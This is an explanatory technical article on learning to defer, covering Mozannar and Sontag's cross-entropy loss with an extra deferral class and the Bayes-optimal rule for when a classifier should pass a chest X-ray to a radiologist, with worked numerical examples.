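# Learning to defer as cost-sensitive classification with a cross-entropy loss

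## The problem of when a classifier should defer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a classifier works alongside an expert (a doctor, a judge, a content moderator, sometimes another model), and the system decides which of the two labels each case. Some online platforms already work roughly like this, with an algorithm filtering out posts that are easy to recognise as unacceptable and human moderators screening the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a single neural network both to label and to defer by slightly changing its loss function, the number that training is meant to reduce.

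### Classifier, rejector and expert

A hospital may want every chest X-ray labeled as normal, pneumonia, or effusion (fluid around the lungs). A model has only the image, while a radiologist also knows the patient's history. Dividing the images between the two is one of the cases that motivated Mozannar and Sontag. They note that neural networks had by then outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia, but that many obstacles to full automation remained. A model that labels some of the images and leaves the others to the radiologist is an intermediate step.

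The image is the input $x$, and its true label $y$ is one of $K$ possibilities (here $K=3$). The classifier $h$ maps $x$ to a label $h(x)$, and the rejector $r$ maps $x$ to 0 or 1. If $r(x)=0$, the classifier's label is used. If $r(x)=1$, the case goes to the expert $M$, whose answer is $m$. The rejector acts first, so the classifier's label is not used in deferred cases. Research on AI-assisted decisions mostly studies the reverse, where the human sees the model's answer and chooses whether to accept it.

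In learning to defer, training changes $h$ and $r$ but not the expert. If the expert is a radiologist, for example, the model has to adapt to her existing strengths and blind spots. This distinguishes learning to defer from related problems such as the one in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, where Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) train several classifiers together with the router that chooses among them.

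The radiologist uses the patient's history, but the rejector receives only $x$ and has to predict from the image when the history would help. Sometimes the image contains a clue. In their X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist who does better on images that show support devices, reasoning that a patient with such devices may well have an earlier record that the radiologist knows about. A rejector can learn to recognise the devices without access to the record.

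There are two probabilities to learn about an image $x$. The class probability $\eta_y(x) = P(Y=y \mid X=x)$ is the chance that the true label is $y$ among cases that look like $x$. The expert correctness $q(x) = P(M=Y \mid X=x)$ is the chance that the expert gets such a case right. Both are unknown, but the hospital has an archive of triples $(x_i, y_i, m_i)$, each containing an image, its true label (say, the consensus of a panel) and the radiologist's answer. The pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and $m_i$ is sampled from the expert's possible responses to that case. Every training image needs its $m_i$, including the easy ones that a finished system would never defer, because the rejector can only learn where the radiologist is weak from cases she answered. Mozannar and Sontag concede that this can be prohibitively expensive for large datasets.

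### What the system pays for a mistake

Let $\ell(x,y,h(x))$ be the cost when the classifier answers, and $\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)$ the cost when the expert does. The general system loss is the average cost of whoever handled the case:

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the population of cases, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of the two terms is switched on for any case. The costs can be anything sensible: a missed pneumonia might cost ten times as much as a false alarm, or the expert's cost might include a fee for her time. Most of the theory uses the plainest choice, where a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, whoever gives it:

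$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

This is simply the error rate of classifier and expert taken together. Four invented X-rays cover everything that can happen.

| Outcome | $y$ | $h(x)$ | $m$ | $r(x)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, right | pneumonia | pneumonia | normal | 0 | $0\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 = 0$ |
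| Predict, wrong | effusion | normal | effusion | 0 | $1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 = 1$ |
| Defer, right | effusion | normal | effusion | 1 | $1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 = 0$ |
| Defer, wrong | normal | normal | pneumonia | 1 | $0\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 = 1$ |

The average loss is 2/4. The classifier alone would also have made two mistakes (on the two effusions), as would the radiologist (on the other two images), so this rejector did no better than either of them alone. With the same classifier and radiologist, a rejector that deferred both effusions and kept the other two images would have had zero loss, and one that did the opposite would have got all four wrong.

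A rejector can't look up the right choice in this table, because it must choose from $x$ alone, before $y$ or $m$ is known. It can only use the probabilities $\eta_y(x)$ and $q(x)$. The 0-1 loss depends on $m$ only through whether $m = y$, so it doesn't matter which wrong label the radiologist chose.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural network does not produce a label directly. For each label $y$ it computes a raw score $g_y(x)$, called a logit, which can be any real number, and $h(x)$ is the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

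$$p_y(x) = \frac{\exp(g_y(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(g_{y'}(x))}.$$

Suppose the logits for normal, pneumonia and effusion are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives outputs of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the outputs.

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a tiny amount, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This doesn't work with the 0-1 loss, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Suppose the image above really shows pneumonia. The classifier answers "normal", so the error is 1. If the pneumonia logit rises from 1 to 1.5, the error is still 1, and it drops to 0 only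 when the logit passes 2. The rejector's output is also either 0 or 1, so it jumps in the same way. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) say that minimising a deferral loss directly is intractable for most families of models because the loss is not continuous or differentiable.

Cross-entropy avoids the problem by charging the network according to the softmax output on the true label:

$$-\log p_y(x).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on the pneumonia image is $-\log 0.245 = 1.41$. Had the image been normal, the loss would have been 0.41. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of label $i$ is $p_i(x) - \mathbb{1}[i=y]$. For the pneumonia image, the derivatives are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, so a gradient descent step raises the pneumonia logit and lowers the other two. If the logits could move freely, one step of size 1 would take them to about 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09. The network would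 then predict pneumonia, and the loss would fall to 0.60. Each small step in this direction lowers the loss, even before the prediction changes.

### Surrogate losses and Bayes-consistency

A surrogate loss is a loss that gradient descent can minimise, used in place of an error count that it cannot. Cross-entropy is the standard surrogate for the ordinary classification error, and with base-2 logarithms it is also an upper bound on that error. When the classifier is wrong, some other label has a softmax output at least as large as the true label's output $p_y(x)$, so $p_y(x)$ is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least 1.

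An upper bound is useful only when the surrogate gets close to zero, and on real X-rays it won't, because some images are ambiguous and radiologists also make mistakes. We therefore need to know whether minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the true error, even when the surrogate's minimum is above zero. For plain classification it does, as the derivative above shows. Averaged over all cases that look like $x$, the derivative becomes $p_i(x) - \eta_i(x)$, which is zero exactly when each softmax output equals the class probability. The label with the highest output is then the most probable label, and no classifier that sees only $x$ can do better than predicting it.

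The general form of this property is Bayes-consistency. Write $\mathcal{E}(g)$ for the average surrogate loss of a set of scores $g$, and let $h_n$ and $r_n$ be the classifier and rejector read off from the scores $g_n$. The surrogate is Bayes-consistent for the system loss if, for every sequence $g_1, g_2, \dots$,

$$\mathcal{E}(g_n) - \inf_{g}\mathcal{E}(g) \to 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_{0\text{-}1}(h_n,r_n) - \inf_{h,r} L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r) \to 0.$$

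Here "inf" is the lowest value that any functions can approach. If the surrogate is driven to its minimum, the classifier and rejector together become as good as any pair could be. Without this property, more data and longer training may only settle the system more firmly on a wrong deferral rule. The implication can also include a rate. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives a consistency bound, which limits the remaining gap in decision quality by a function of the remaining gap in the surrogate.

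Bayes-consistency is better treated as a minimum requirement than as a prediction of accuracy, because it assumes that training can choose any function. Real training searches a restricted family, such as linear models or networks of one size, and the best member of that family may be far from the best function. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result for classifiers that split the input space with a single flat boundary. If the best such boundary makes any errors, a predictor learned with a convex surrogate (a bowl-shaped loss, such as cross-entropy as a function of the logits) can have arbitrarily high error.

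### From the reject option to learning to defer

Classifiers that may decline to answer date back to the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the reading of smudged or badly printed characters as a statistical decision, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each outcome, including rejection. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) credit Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections with the cost-based model, in which each rejection has a constant cost $c$ and the best system abstains whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds $c$. Selective classification instead constrains coverage, the share of cases that the classifier handles itself, without assigning a cost to rejection. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions lead to the same kind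 of rule, which combines the best ordinary classifier with a threshold on its expected loss.

For a long time the usual method was to train a classifier and reject inputs on which its confidence was low. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, showed how this can fail when the family of classifiers is limited. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, the best linear classifier switches label at a point $\theta$, and the inputs worth rejecting are all those below some other point. A confidence threshold rejects a band centred on $\theta$, and no choice of width makes that band match the right region. They proposed learning two functions together, a predictor $h$ and a separate rejector $r$, each from its own family, and proved consistency for a convex surrogate of the resulting loss.

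That proof covered two labels. In 2019 Chenri Ni and colleagues showed that the same surrogates cannot be consistent when there are more than two labels, and Mozannar and Sontag took up the problem this left open.

The reject option does not model who handles a rejected case, and it assigns every rejection the same penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, added a decision-maker who handles those cases and named the problem learning to defer. One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate and uncertain on non-pigmented cases. Chow's rule would have the model pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras et al. also showed that rejection with a constant penalty is the special case in which the expert's loss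 is the same on every example. They trained their system with a mixture-of-experts objective, in which a learned gate weighs the model's loss against the expert's.

Mozannar and Sontag kept the expert but changed the loss. They gave the network one output beyond the $K$ labels, the deferral class $\bot$, and deferred whenever its score was at least as high as that of every label. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) call this the score-based formulation, as distinct from the 2016 predictor-rejector formulation, which uses separate functions for the predictor and the rejector. A consistent multiclass loss has been easier to find for the score-based formulation, according to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025). However, a single set of scores cannot solve some problems that a separate predictor and rejector handle easily, unless the model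 family becomes more complex.

Cortes and colleagues had considered something close to Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 approach and decided against it. They argued that cost-sensitive learning, in which different decisions carry different costs, presupposes a distribution over the classes, and that the rejection symbol "is not a class", since no case has it as its true label. Mozannar and Sontag's version needs only a cost for each of the $K+1$ possible actions on each case, and the triples $(x,y,m)$ supply all of these costs.

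## The best possible deferral rule

If the hospital knew $\eta_y(x)$ and $q(x)$ exactly for every X-ray, it could write down the best classifier and rejector without training anything. Mozannar and Sontag derive this pair in Proposition 2 of their paper and designed their loss so that minimising it recovers the same pair.

### Deriving the rule

Consider a single image $x$. The system can answer with one of the $K$ labels or defer. Among all cases that look like $x$, the label $k$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$ and the expert is wrong with probability $1-q(x)$. The expected 0-1 loss at $x$ is therefore

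$$\begin{cases} 1-\eta_{h(x)}(x) & \text{if } r(x)=0,\\ 1-q(x) & \text{if } r(x)=1, \end{cases}$$

and $L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)$ is the average of this quantity over all images. If $h$ and $r$ can be any functions at all, their values at one image do not constrain their values at another. Minimising the average then amounts to minimising the loss at each image separately.

The classifier appears only in the upper line, which is smallest when $h(x)$ is the most probable label. That choice is also safe when the system defers, because the classifier's label then has no effect. The rejector has to compare $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$ with $1-q(x)$ and pick the smaller. This gives

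$$h^B(x)=\arg\max_y \eta_y(x), \qquad r^B(x)=\mathbb{1}\big[\,q(x)\ \ge\ \max_y \eta_y(x)\,\big],$$

where the $B$ stands for Bayes, the usual name for a rule that is optimal when the probabilities are known.

Suppose the probabilities of normal, pneumonia and effusion are $\eta=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The best label is "normal", which has an error of 0.5. If the radiologist is right on such images with probability $q=0.6$, deferring lowers the error to 0.4. If $q=0.4$, deferring raises the error from 0.5 to 0.6, so the classifier should answer. In both cases, the wrong decision adds 0.1 to the error, the gap between $q$ and the largest class probability. A rejector that errs only on images where this gap is small therefore adds very little error.

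When $q=0.5$, the two actions have the same expected loss, so either is optimal. Mozannar and Sontag's rule uses "$\ge$" and defers these cases to the expert, while the rule in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) uses a strict inequality and keeps them with the model. The best classifier is not unique either, since it can output any label on deferred images without changing the system loss. A limited classifier can benefit from this freedom, as the two-group example below illustrates.

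Under Chow's constant rejection cost $c$, the threshold on the classifier's confidence is $1-c$ for every image. With a real expert, the threshold is $q(x)$, which varies with $x$ and can also vary with time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces $q(x)$ with $q_t(x)$, the expert's correctness at step $t$ of a working session, and keeps the rest of the rule. It cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If $q_t(x)$ fell from 0.8274 to 0.7170 for an image whose most probable label has probability 0.75, the system should defer the image in the early morning and keep it in the late morning.

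### When the expert knows no more than the image

Suppose the radiologist sees only the image. She may read it well or badly, and she may answer at random, but nothing in her answer depends on the true label except through $x$. In the language of probability, $M$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$. Then

$$q(x)=\sum_{y} P(M=y\mid X=x)\,\eta_y(x)$$
$$\phantom{q(x)}\le\ \max_{y}\eta_y(x)\,\sum_{y}P(M=y\mid X=x)\ =\ \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

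Such an expert can at best match the ideal classifier, and does so only if she always gives a most probable label. On the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, a radiologist who gave each answer with the probability that it is true would be right with probability $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$.

At the other extreme, suppose an image leaves two labels equally likely, $\eta=(0.5,0.5)$, and a radiologist finds the diagnosis in the patient's record, so $q=1$. The ideal classifier is wrong on half of such images, and more training data would not help because the image doesn't contain the answer. Deferring removes the error, and the rejector only needs to recognise images of this kind.

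An expert's extra information does not always justify deferring to her. Suppose the record settles the diagnosis in 40% of cases and the radiologist flips a coin in the rest. She is right with probability $0.4+0.6\times 0.5=0.7$. The system should defer to her when $\eta=(0.5,0.5)$ but not when $\eta=(0.9,0.1)$, although she has the same private knowledge in both situations.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses records to test whether experts have such knowledge. Its null hypothesis is that $M$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$. The test pairs cases with nearly identical recorded features, swaps the two expert answers within each pair with probability 1/2, and repeats the swapping to make many shuffled datasets. If the answers depend only on the recorded features plus noise, the swaps should not systematically change the experts' error. If the experts' real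 error is lower than in almost all the shuffled datasets, they were probably using information outside the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. This alone doesn't establish whether deferral would help. A deferring system passes on the expert's answer unaltered, so it benefits only if it can identify patients on whom the physicians are more accurate than the score. A system that combined the two judgements might benefit from the physicians' information even without such patients.

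### When the classifier is not ideal

The inequality compares the expert with $h^B$, but a trained classifier usually does worse than $h^B$. Its family of functions may be too simple to represent $h^B$, or the archive may hold too few examples for training to find it. For a given classifier $h$, we should instead compare $q(x)$ with $\eta_{h(x)}(x)$, the probability of the label that $h$ chooses.

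Suppose a poor classifier answers "effusion" on the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$. It is right with probability 0.2, so the system should defer to the radiologist with $q=0.4$, or to the one who guesses in proportion to $\eta$ and is right with probability 0.38. An ideal classifier would be right with probability 0.5, so the system should not defer to either of them.

So deferral can help because the expert has information that is missing from $x$, because the model's capacity is limited, or because its training data are limited. A larger model can remove the second advantage and more data the third, but neither can supply the missing information. Mozannar and Sontag expect concentrating on the expert's weak regions to help a classifier most when its capacity or training data are limited.

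Okati and colleagues prove the rule for a fixed classifier with general losses, and they add a limit $b$ on the share of cases the expert can take. The optimal policy defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold $t$. Without a limit, $t=0$. If that would defer more than a share $b$ of the cases, $t$ rises until the deferred share is within the limit, so the expert gets the cases where the difference in expected loss is largest. Research on deferral with a fixed classifier continues under the name post-hoc learning to defer, for instance in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026).

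### The confidence-score method

The Bayes rule compares two probabilities, so an obvious approach is to estimate each with its own model. Mozannar and Sontag describe this confidence-score method in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, ignoring the expert, and take its highest softmax output as its confidence.
2. Train a second model to predict from $x_i$ whether $m_i=y_i$, and take its output as the confidence in the expert.
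3. Defer whenever the second number is at least as large as the first.

They attribute the method to Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), who used a variant of it in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* on photographs of the back of the eye. Raghu and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar. They then trained two small networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the grading network's errors, and ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. The doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the grading network alone about 4%. Giving some images to the network and the rest to doctors lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

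Part of that improvement came from having several doctors grade the images that the network left to them, which a system with one fixed expert can't do. The predictor of doctors' errors was also rough. Its training labels recorded whether the doctors disagreed with each other, so an image they all misread in the same way counted as easy. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the true difference in error, the results were much better, so better error estimates could have improved the system a good deal.

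With unlimited data and unrestricted models, the method reaches the optimal rule. Cross-entropy training makes the classifier's outputs converge to the class probabilities, so its highest output converges to $\max_y\eta_y(x)$. The second model is an ordinary binary classifier that predicts whether the expert is right, so its output converges to $q(x)$. Comparing the two numbers gives $r^B$.

In practice both numbers have to be accurate as probabilities. If the true probability of the chosen label is 0.5 but the network reports 0.7, the system keeps a case that it should give to an expert with $q=0.6$. This can happen even when the classifier always picks the best label. Raghu and colleagues encountered this problem and recalibrated their grading network's output before measuring its error on each image.

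One practical advantage is that the classifier can learn from every labeled image, including those the expert never saw. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) study this approach, which they call staged learning, in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. If the family of classifiers contains the best possible one and expert answers are scarce, they obtain a tighter upper bound on the system's error for staged learning than for joint learning from the few cases with expert answers. A hospital with 200,000 labeled X-rays and 2,000 answers from its radiologist might reasonably start with staged learning.

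### The two-group example

The method's weakness is that the classifier doesn't take the expert into account. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a population made up of a majority group and a minority group, two labels, and a classifier and rejector that can each draw only a linear boundary. A linear boundary is the best way to separate the labels in the minority group. The majority group consists of two clusters, one where only a complicated curve separates the labels and one where nothing in $x$ does. The expert labels the whole majority group perfectly, because she can follow the curve in the first cluster and has side information for the second.

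Training a classifier alone selects the line with the lowest average error over everybody. Most of the weight lies on the majority group, whose labels no line can separate, so the result will probably suit neither group. It is better to fit the classifier only to the minority group and use the rejector's line to divide the groups. If a line can divide them, this classifier and rejector together have the same error as the unrestricted Bayes rule.

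The loss is easy to compute in a smaller version with invented numbers, where four tight clusters of cases sit at the corners of a square. The expert is always correct on the two right-hand clusters and correct half the time on the two left-hand ones.

| Cluster | Share of cases | True label | Classifier trained alone | Classifier trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 20% | pneumonia | normal | pneumonia |
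| Bottom left | 20% | normal | normal | normal |
| Top right | 30% | normal | normal | pneumonia (deferred) |
| Bottom right | 30% | pneumonia | pneumonia | normal (deferred) |

No straight line gets all four corners right. On its own, the best line misses one of the left-hand clusters, for an error of 20%. In the table it misses the top left. The best rejector for this classifier defers that cluster, where the expert is wrong half the time, so the system error is 10%. With joint training, the classifier's line can run horizontally and the rejector's vertically, which gives no errors. The horizontal line would be wrong on 60% of cases if it had to label everything. Any line that belongs to an error-free system is wrong on at least 30% of cases by itself, so a search for the most accurate classifier will never select one.

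Okati and colleagues explain the effect through gradients. At the optimum for full automation, the average gradient of the classifier's loss over all cases is zero. If the average over the deferred cases is not zero, the total gradient over the kept cases must be equal and opposite to the total over the deferred cases. A small step that lowers the loss on the kept cases then improves the system, so the classifier trained for full automation is suboptimal under deferral.

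Charusaie and colleagues bound how much worse staged learning can be than joint learning, assuming two labels and perfect optimisation. They measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For any families $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers and $\mathcal{R}$ of rejectors, some distribution and expert make the staged system worse than the joint one by at least $1/(d(\mathcal{H})+1)$. Lines in the plane have $d=3$, so the gap can be at least 1/4. The gap in the square example comes arbitrarily close to 1/4 if the four clusters are nearly equal in size, with the left-hand ones slightly smaller, and the expert is always wrong on the left. Charusaie and colleagues also show that families of given richness can be chosen so that the worst-case gap is at most $d(\mathcal{R})/d(\mathcal{H})$, which is small when the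 classifiers are much richer than the rejectors. The hospital may still need its radiologist in that case, but it loses little by training the classifier without her answers.

Joint training succeeds in these examples if it minimises the system loss over both lines, which is computationally hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that even when an error-free pair of linear boundaries exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a pair with error below 1/2 by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false. On simulated data with an error-free pair, neither the confidence-score method nor the 2020 loss found it, but a slow, exact search over both boundaries came close to zero error.

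## Deferral as an extra class with its own cost

The Bayes rule compares the classifier's best label with the expert, but a system can also decide in one step. For each X-ray, it chooses among $K+1$ actions, which are to give one of the $K$ labels or to defer to the radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag attach a cost to every action, which turns learning to defer into cost-sensitive classification, where the aim is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each input. They propose a loss for cost-sensitive classification in general, which becomes the 2020 loss, $L_{CE}$, when the costs are those of deferral.

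### A cost for every action

Take one case $(x,y,m)$ from the hospital's archive. Answering with label $i$ costs 0 if $i$ is the true label and 1 otherwise, and deferring costs 0 if the radiologist was right and 1 if she was wrong:

$$c(i)=\mathbb{1}[i\neq y]\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K, \qquad c(\bot)=\mathbb{1}[m\neq y].$$

The four invented X-rays from the table of outcomes then have these cost vectors:

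| $y$ | $m$ | $c$(normal) | $c$(pneumonia) | $c$(effusion) | $c(\bot)$ | Action taken | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | pneumonia | 0 |
| effusion | effusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | normal | 1 |
| effusion | effusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\bot$ | 0 |
| normal | pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\bot$ | 1 |

The costs paid are the same as the losses computed earlier from $h$ and $r$. This holds in general. Let $a(x)$ be the action the system takes, so that $a(x)=\bot$ when $r(x)=1$ and $a(x)=h(x)$ when $r(x)=0$. On every case,

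$$c(a(x)) = \mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1],$$

and averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[c(a(x))]=L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)$. In the other direction, any function $a$ that picks one of the $K+1$ actions determines a rejector, and it determines a classifier on the images that the system keeps, the only ones where the classifier's label matters. So the two problems have the same lowest value, and a solution of one translates directly into a solution of the other. Among all cases that look like $x$, label $i$ costs $1-\eta_i(x)$ on average and $\bot$ costs $1-q(x)$, so the cheapest action is the one that the Bayes rule picks.

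In ordinary classification, every cost vector has exactly one zero. Here, when the radiologist gets a case right, the cost vector has two zeros, one on the true label and one on $\bot$, and the loss has to accommodate both.

Nothing in the argument depends on the costs being 0 or 1. For the general system loss, set $c(i)=\ell(x,y,i)$ and $c(\bot)=\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)$.

Mozannar and Sontag also describe the reduction in a second way, which answers the objection that rejection "is not a class". They treat $\bot$ as a class and look for a distribution over the $K+1$ classes under which the ordinary error count and the system loss have the same minimiser. One way to produce such data is to keep every X-ray with its true label and add a second copy, labelled $\bot$, of each X-ray that the radiologist got right. The four X-rays above then become six.

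Suppose an ordinary $(K+1)$-class classifier runs on the copied data. If the radiologist was right, there are two copies. Answering $y$ or $\bot$ gets one of them wrong, and any other answer gets both wrong. If she was wrong, there is only one copy, and every answer except $y$ gets it wrong. Either way, the number of errors equals the system's cost on that case plus $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$. The extra term doesn't depend on the classifier, so a classifier that minimises the errors on the copied data also minimises the system loss. The actions in the table make 0, 2, 1 and 1 errors on the copies, for a total of four, which is the system's two errors plus the two cases that the radiologist got right.

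### From costs to a cross-entropy loss

The network needs one more output. It computes logits $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for the labels and $g_\bot$ for deferral, and the softmax now runs over all $K+1$ of them, so that the outputs $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\bot$ together sum to 1. The general loss is

$$\tilde L_{CE}(g,c) = -\sum_{i}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log p_i,$$

where both $i$ and $j$ range over the $K$ labels and $\bot$. The bracket is the weight $w_i$ of action $i$, and it measures how much cheaper that action is than the worst one available on the case. Plain cross-entropy puts a weight of 1 on the true label and nothing on the others. This loss puts some weight on every action that is cheaper than the worst.

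Suppose an image shows pneumonia and $K=3$. The largest cost is 1, because the two wrong labels always cost 1.

| Action | Cost, expert right | Weight, expert right | Cost, expert wrong | Weight, expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| effusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\bot$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the true label and, if the expert is right, $\bot$ keep any weight. The sum collapses to

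$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\bot.$$

Mozannar and Sontag train with this loss. It is also the ordinary $(K+1)$-class cross-entropy summed over the copied data, since each copy labeled $\bot$ contributes one term $-\log p_\bot$. Without the action $\bot$, the general loss reduces to cross-entropy on the labels.

The general form covers cases that $L_{CE}$ does not, such as rejection at a constant cost $c$ between 0 and 1 with no expert to model. The weight on $\bot$ is then $1-c$ for every example, and the loss is $-\log p_y-(1-c)\log p_\bot$. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this loss settles the multiclass problem that Ni and colleagues left open in 2019.

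As an example with unequal costs, suppose there are only two labels, a missed pneumonia costs 10, and a false alarm costs 1. On some image the probability of pneumonia is 0.2. Answering "normal" costs $0.2\times 10=2$ on average, and answering "pneumonia" costs $0.8\times 1=0.8$. On such images the radiologist misses 1 in 20 of the pneumonias and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10 of the healthy patients, so deferring costs $0.1+0.08=0.18$. The largest cost is 10 on a pneumonia case and 1 on a healthy one, which averages $0.2\times 10+0.8\times 1=2.8$. Subtracting each option's average cost from 2.8 gives average weights of 0.8 for "normal", 2 for "pneumonia" and 2.62 for $\bot$.

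The softmax outputs that minimize the expected loss are proportional to these average weights, so they are 0.15, 0.37 and 0.48. The output for deferral is the largest, so the system correctly defers. If the radiologist were unavailable, the best action would be to predict "pneumonia", even though the image is four times as likely to show a healthy patient.

### Why the weight is the largest cost minus the action's own

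Cross-entropy raises the outputs that have large weights, but a good system should prefer actions with small costs, so the costs must be negated. With $-c(i)$ as the weight, however, the loss is $\sum_i c(i)\log p_i$. Training could reduce this loss without limit by sending the output of any costly action to zero, and would gain nothing by distinguishing among the low-cost actions. Adding a large enough constant to all the weights for a case fixes this by making every weight nonnegative, and it leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

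The largest cost is the smallest constant that keeps every weight from being negative. With the 0-1 costs, using 0.9 instead of 1 would give each wrong label a weight of $-0.1$, and the loss could again fall forever. The largest cost can differ from case to case, as in the pneumonia example, but this does no harm because the same amount is added to the weight of every action within a case.

A larger constant is safe but wasteful. Take the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and a radiologist with $q=0.6$. With a constant $C$ instead of 1, the average weights are $C-1+\eta_i$ for the labels and $C-1+q$ for $\bot$. Dividing each by their sum gives the outputs that minimise the loss:

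| $C$ | normal | pneumonia | effusion | $\bot$ | $\bot$ minus normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.1250 | 0.3750 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.003 |

The system should defer in every row, and with unlimited data it would. But a trained network only approximates these outputs. If its output for $\bot$ were 0.01 too low and its output for "normal" 0.01 too high, it would still defer with $C=1$ but would wrongly answer "normal" with $C=2$.

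The gap between the outputs is $0.1/\big((K+1)(C-1)+1.6\big)$. It doesn't depend on the number of labels $K$ when $C=1$, but it falls below 0.001 when $C=2$ and $K=100$. Part of this drop occurs because softmax outputs over many actions are all small. The gap between the logits is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on $K$. It is $\log(0.6/0.5)=0.18$ with $C=1$ and $\log(1.6/1.5)=0.06$ with $C=2$, so it still shrinks by about two thirds when $C$ doubles.

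Raising $C$ by 1 adds 1 to the weight of all $K+1$ actions on every case, including the wrong labels. Label smoothing deliberately does a milder version of this in ordinary classification, but here it would be an unintended effect of the choice of constant. It also happens when the costs themselves raise the maximum. For example, if deferring to an expert who turns out to be wrong costs more than 1 because the hospital also pays her a fee, the wrong labels on those cases get a positive weight.

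### What one training step does

Write $W=\sum_i w_i$ for the total weight on a case. Since $\log p_i = g_i-\log\sum_k \exp(g_k)$, the loss is

$$\tilde L_{CE} = -\sum_i w_i\,g_i + W\log\sum_k \exp(g_k).$$

The derivative of the last logarithm with respect to $g_i$ is $p_i$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L_{CE}}{\partial g_i} = W\,p_i - w_i.$$

For $L_{CE}$ the total weight is 1 when the expert is wrong and 2 when she is right. This gives the following derivatives:

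| Logit | Expert wrong | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
| true label $y$ | $p_y-1$ | $2p_y-1$ |
| each other label $i$ | $p_i$ | $2p_i$ |
| $\bot$ | $p_\bot$ | $2p_\bot-1$ |

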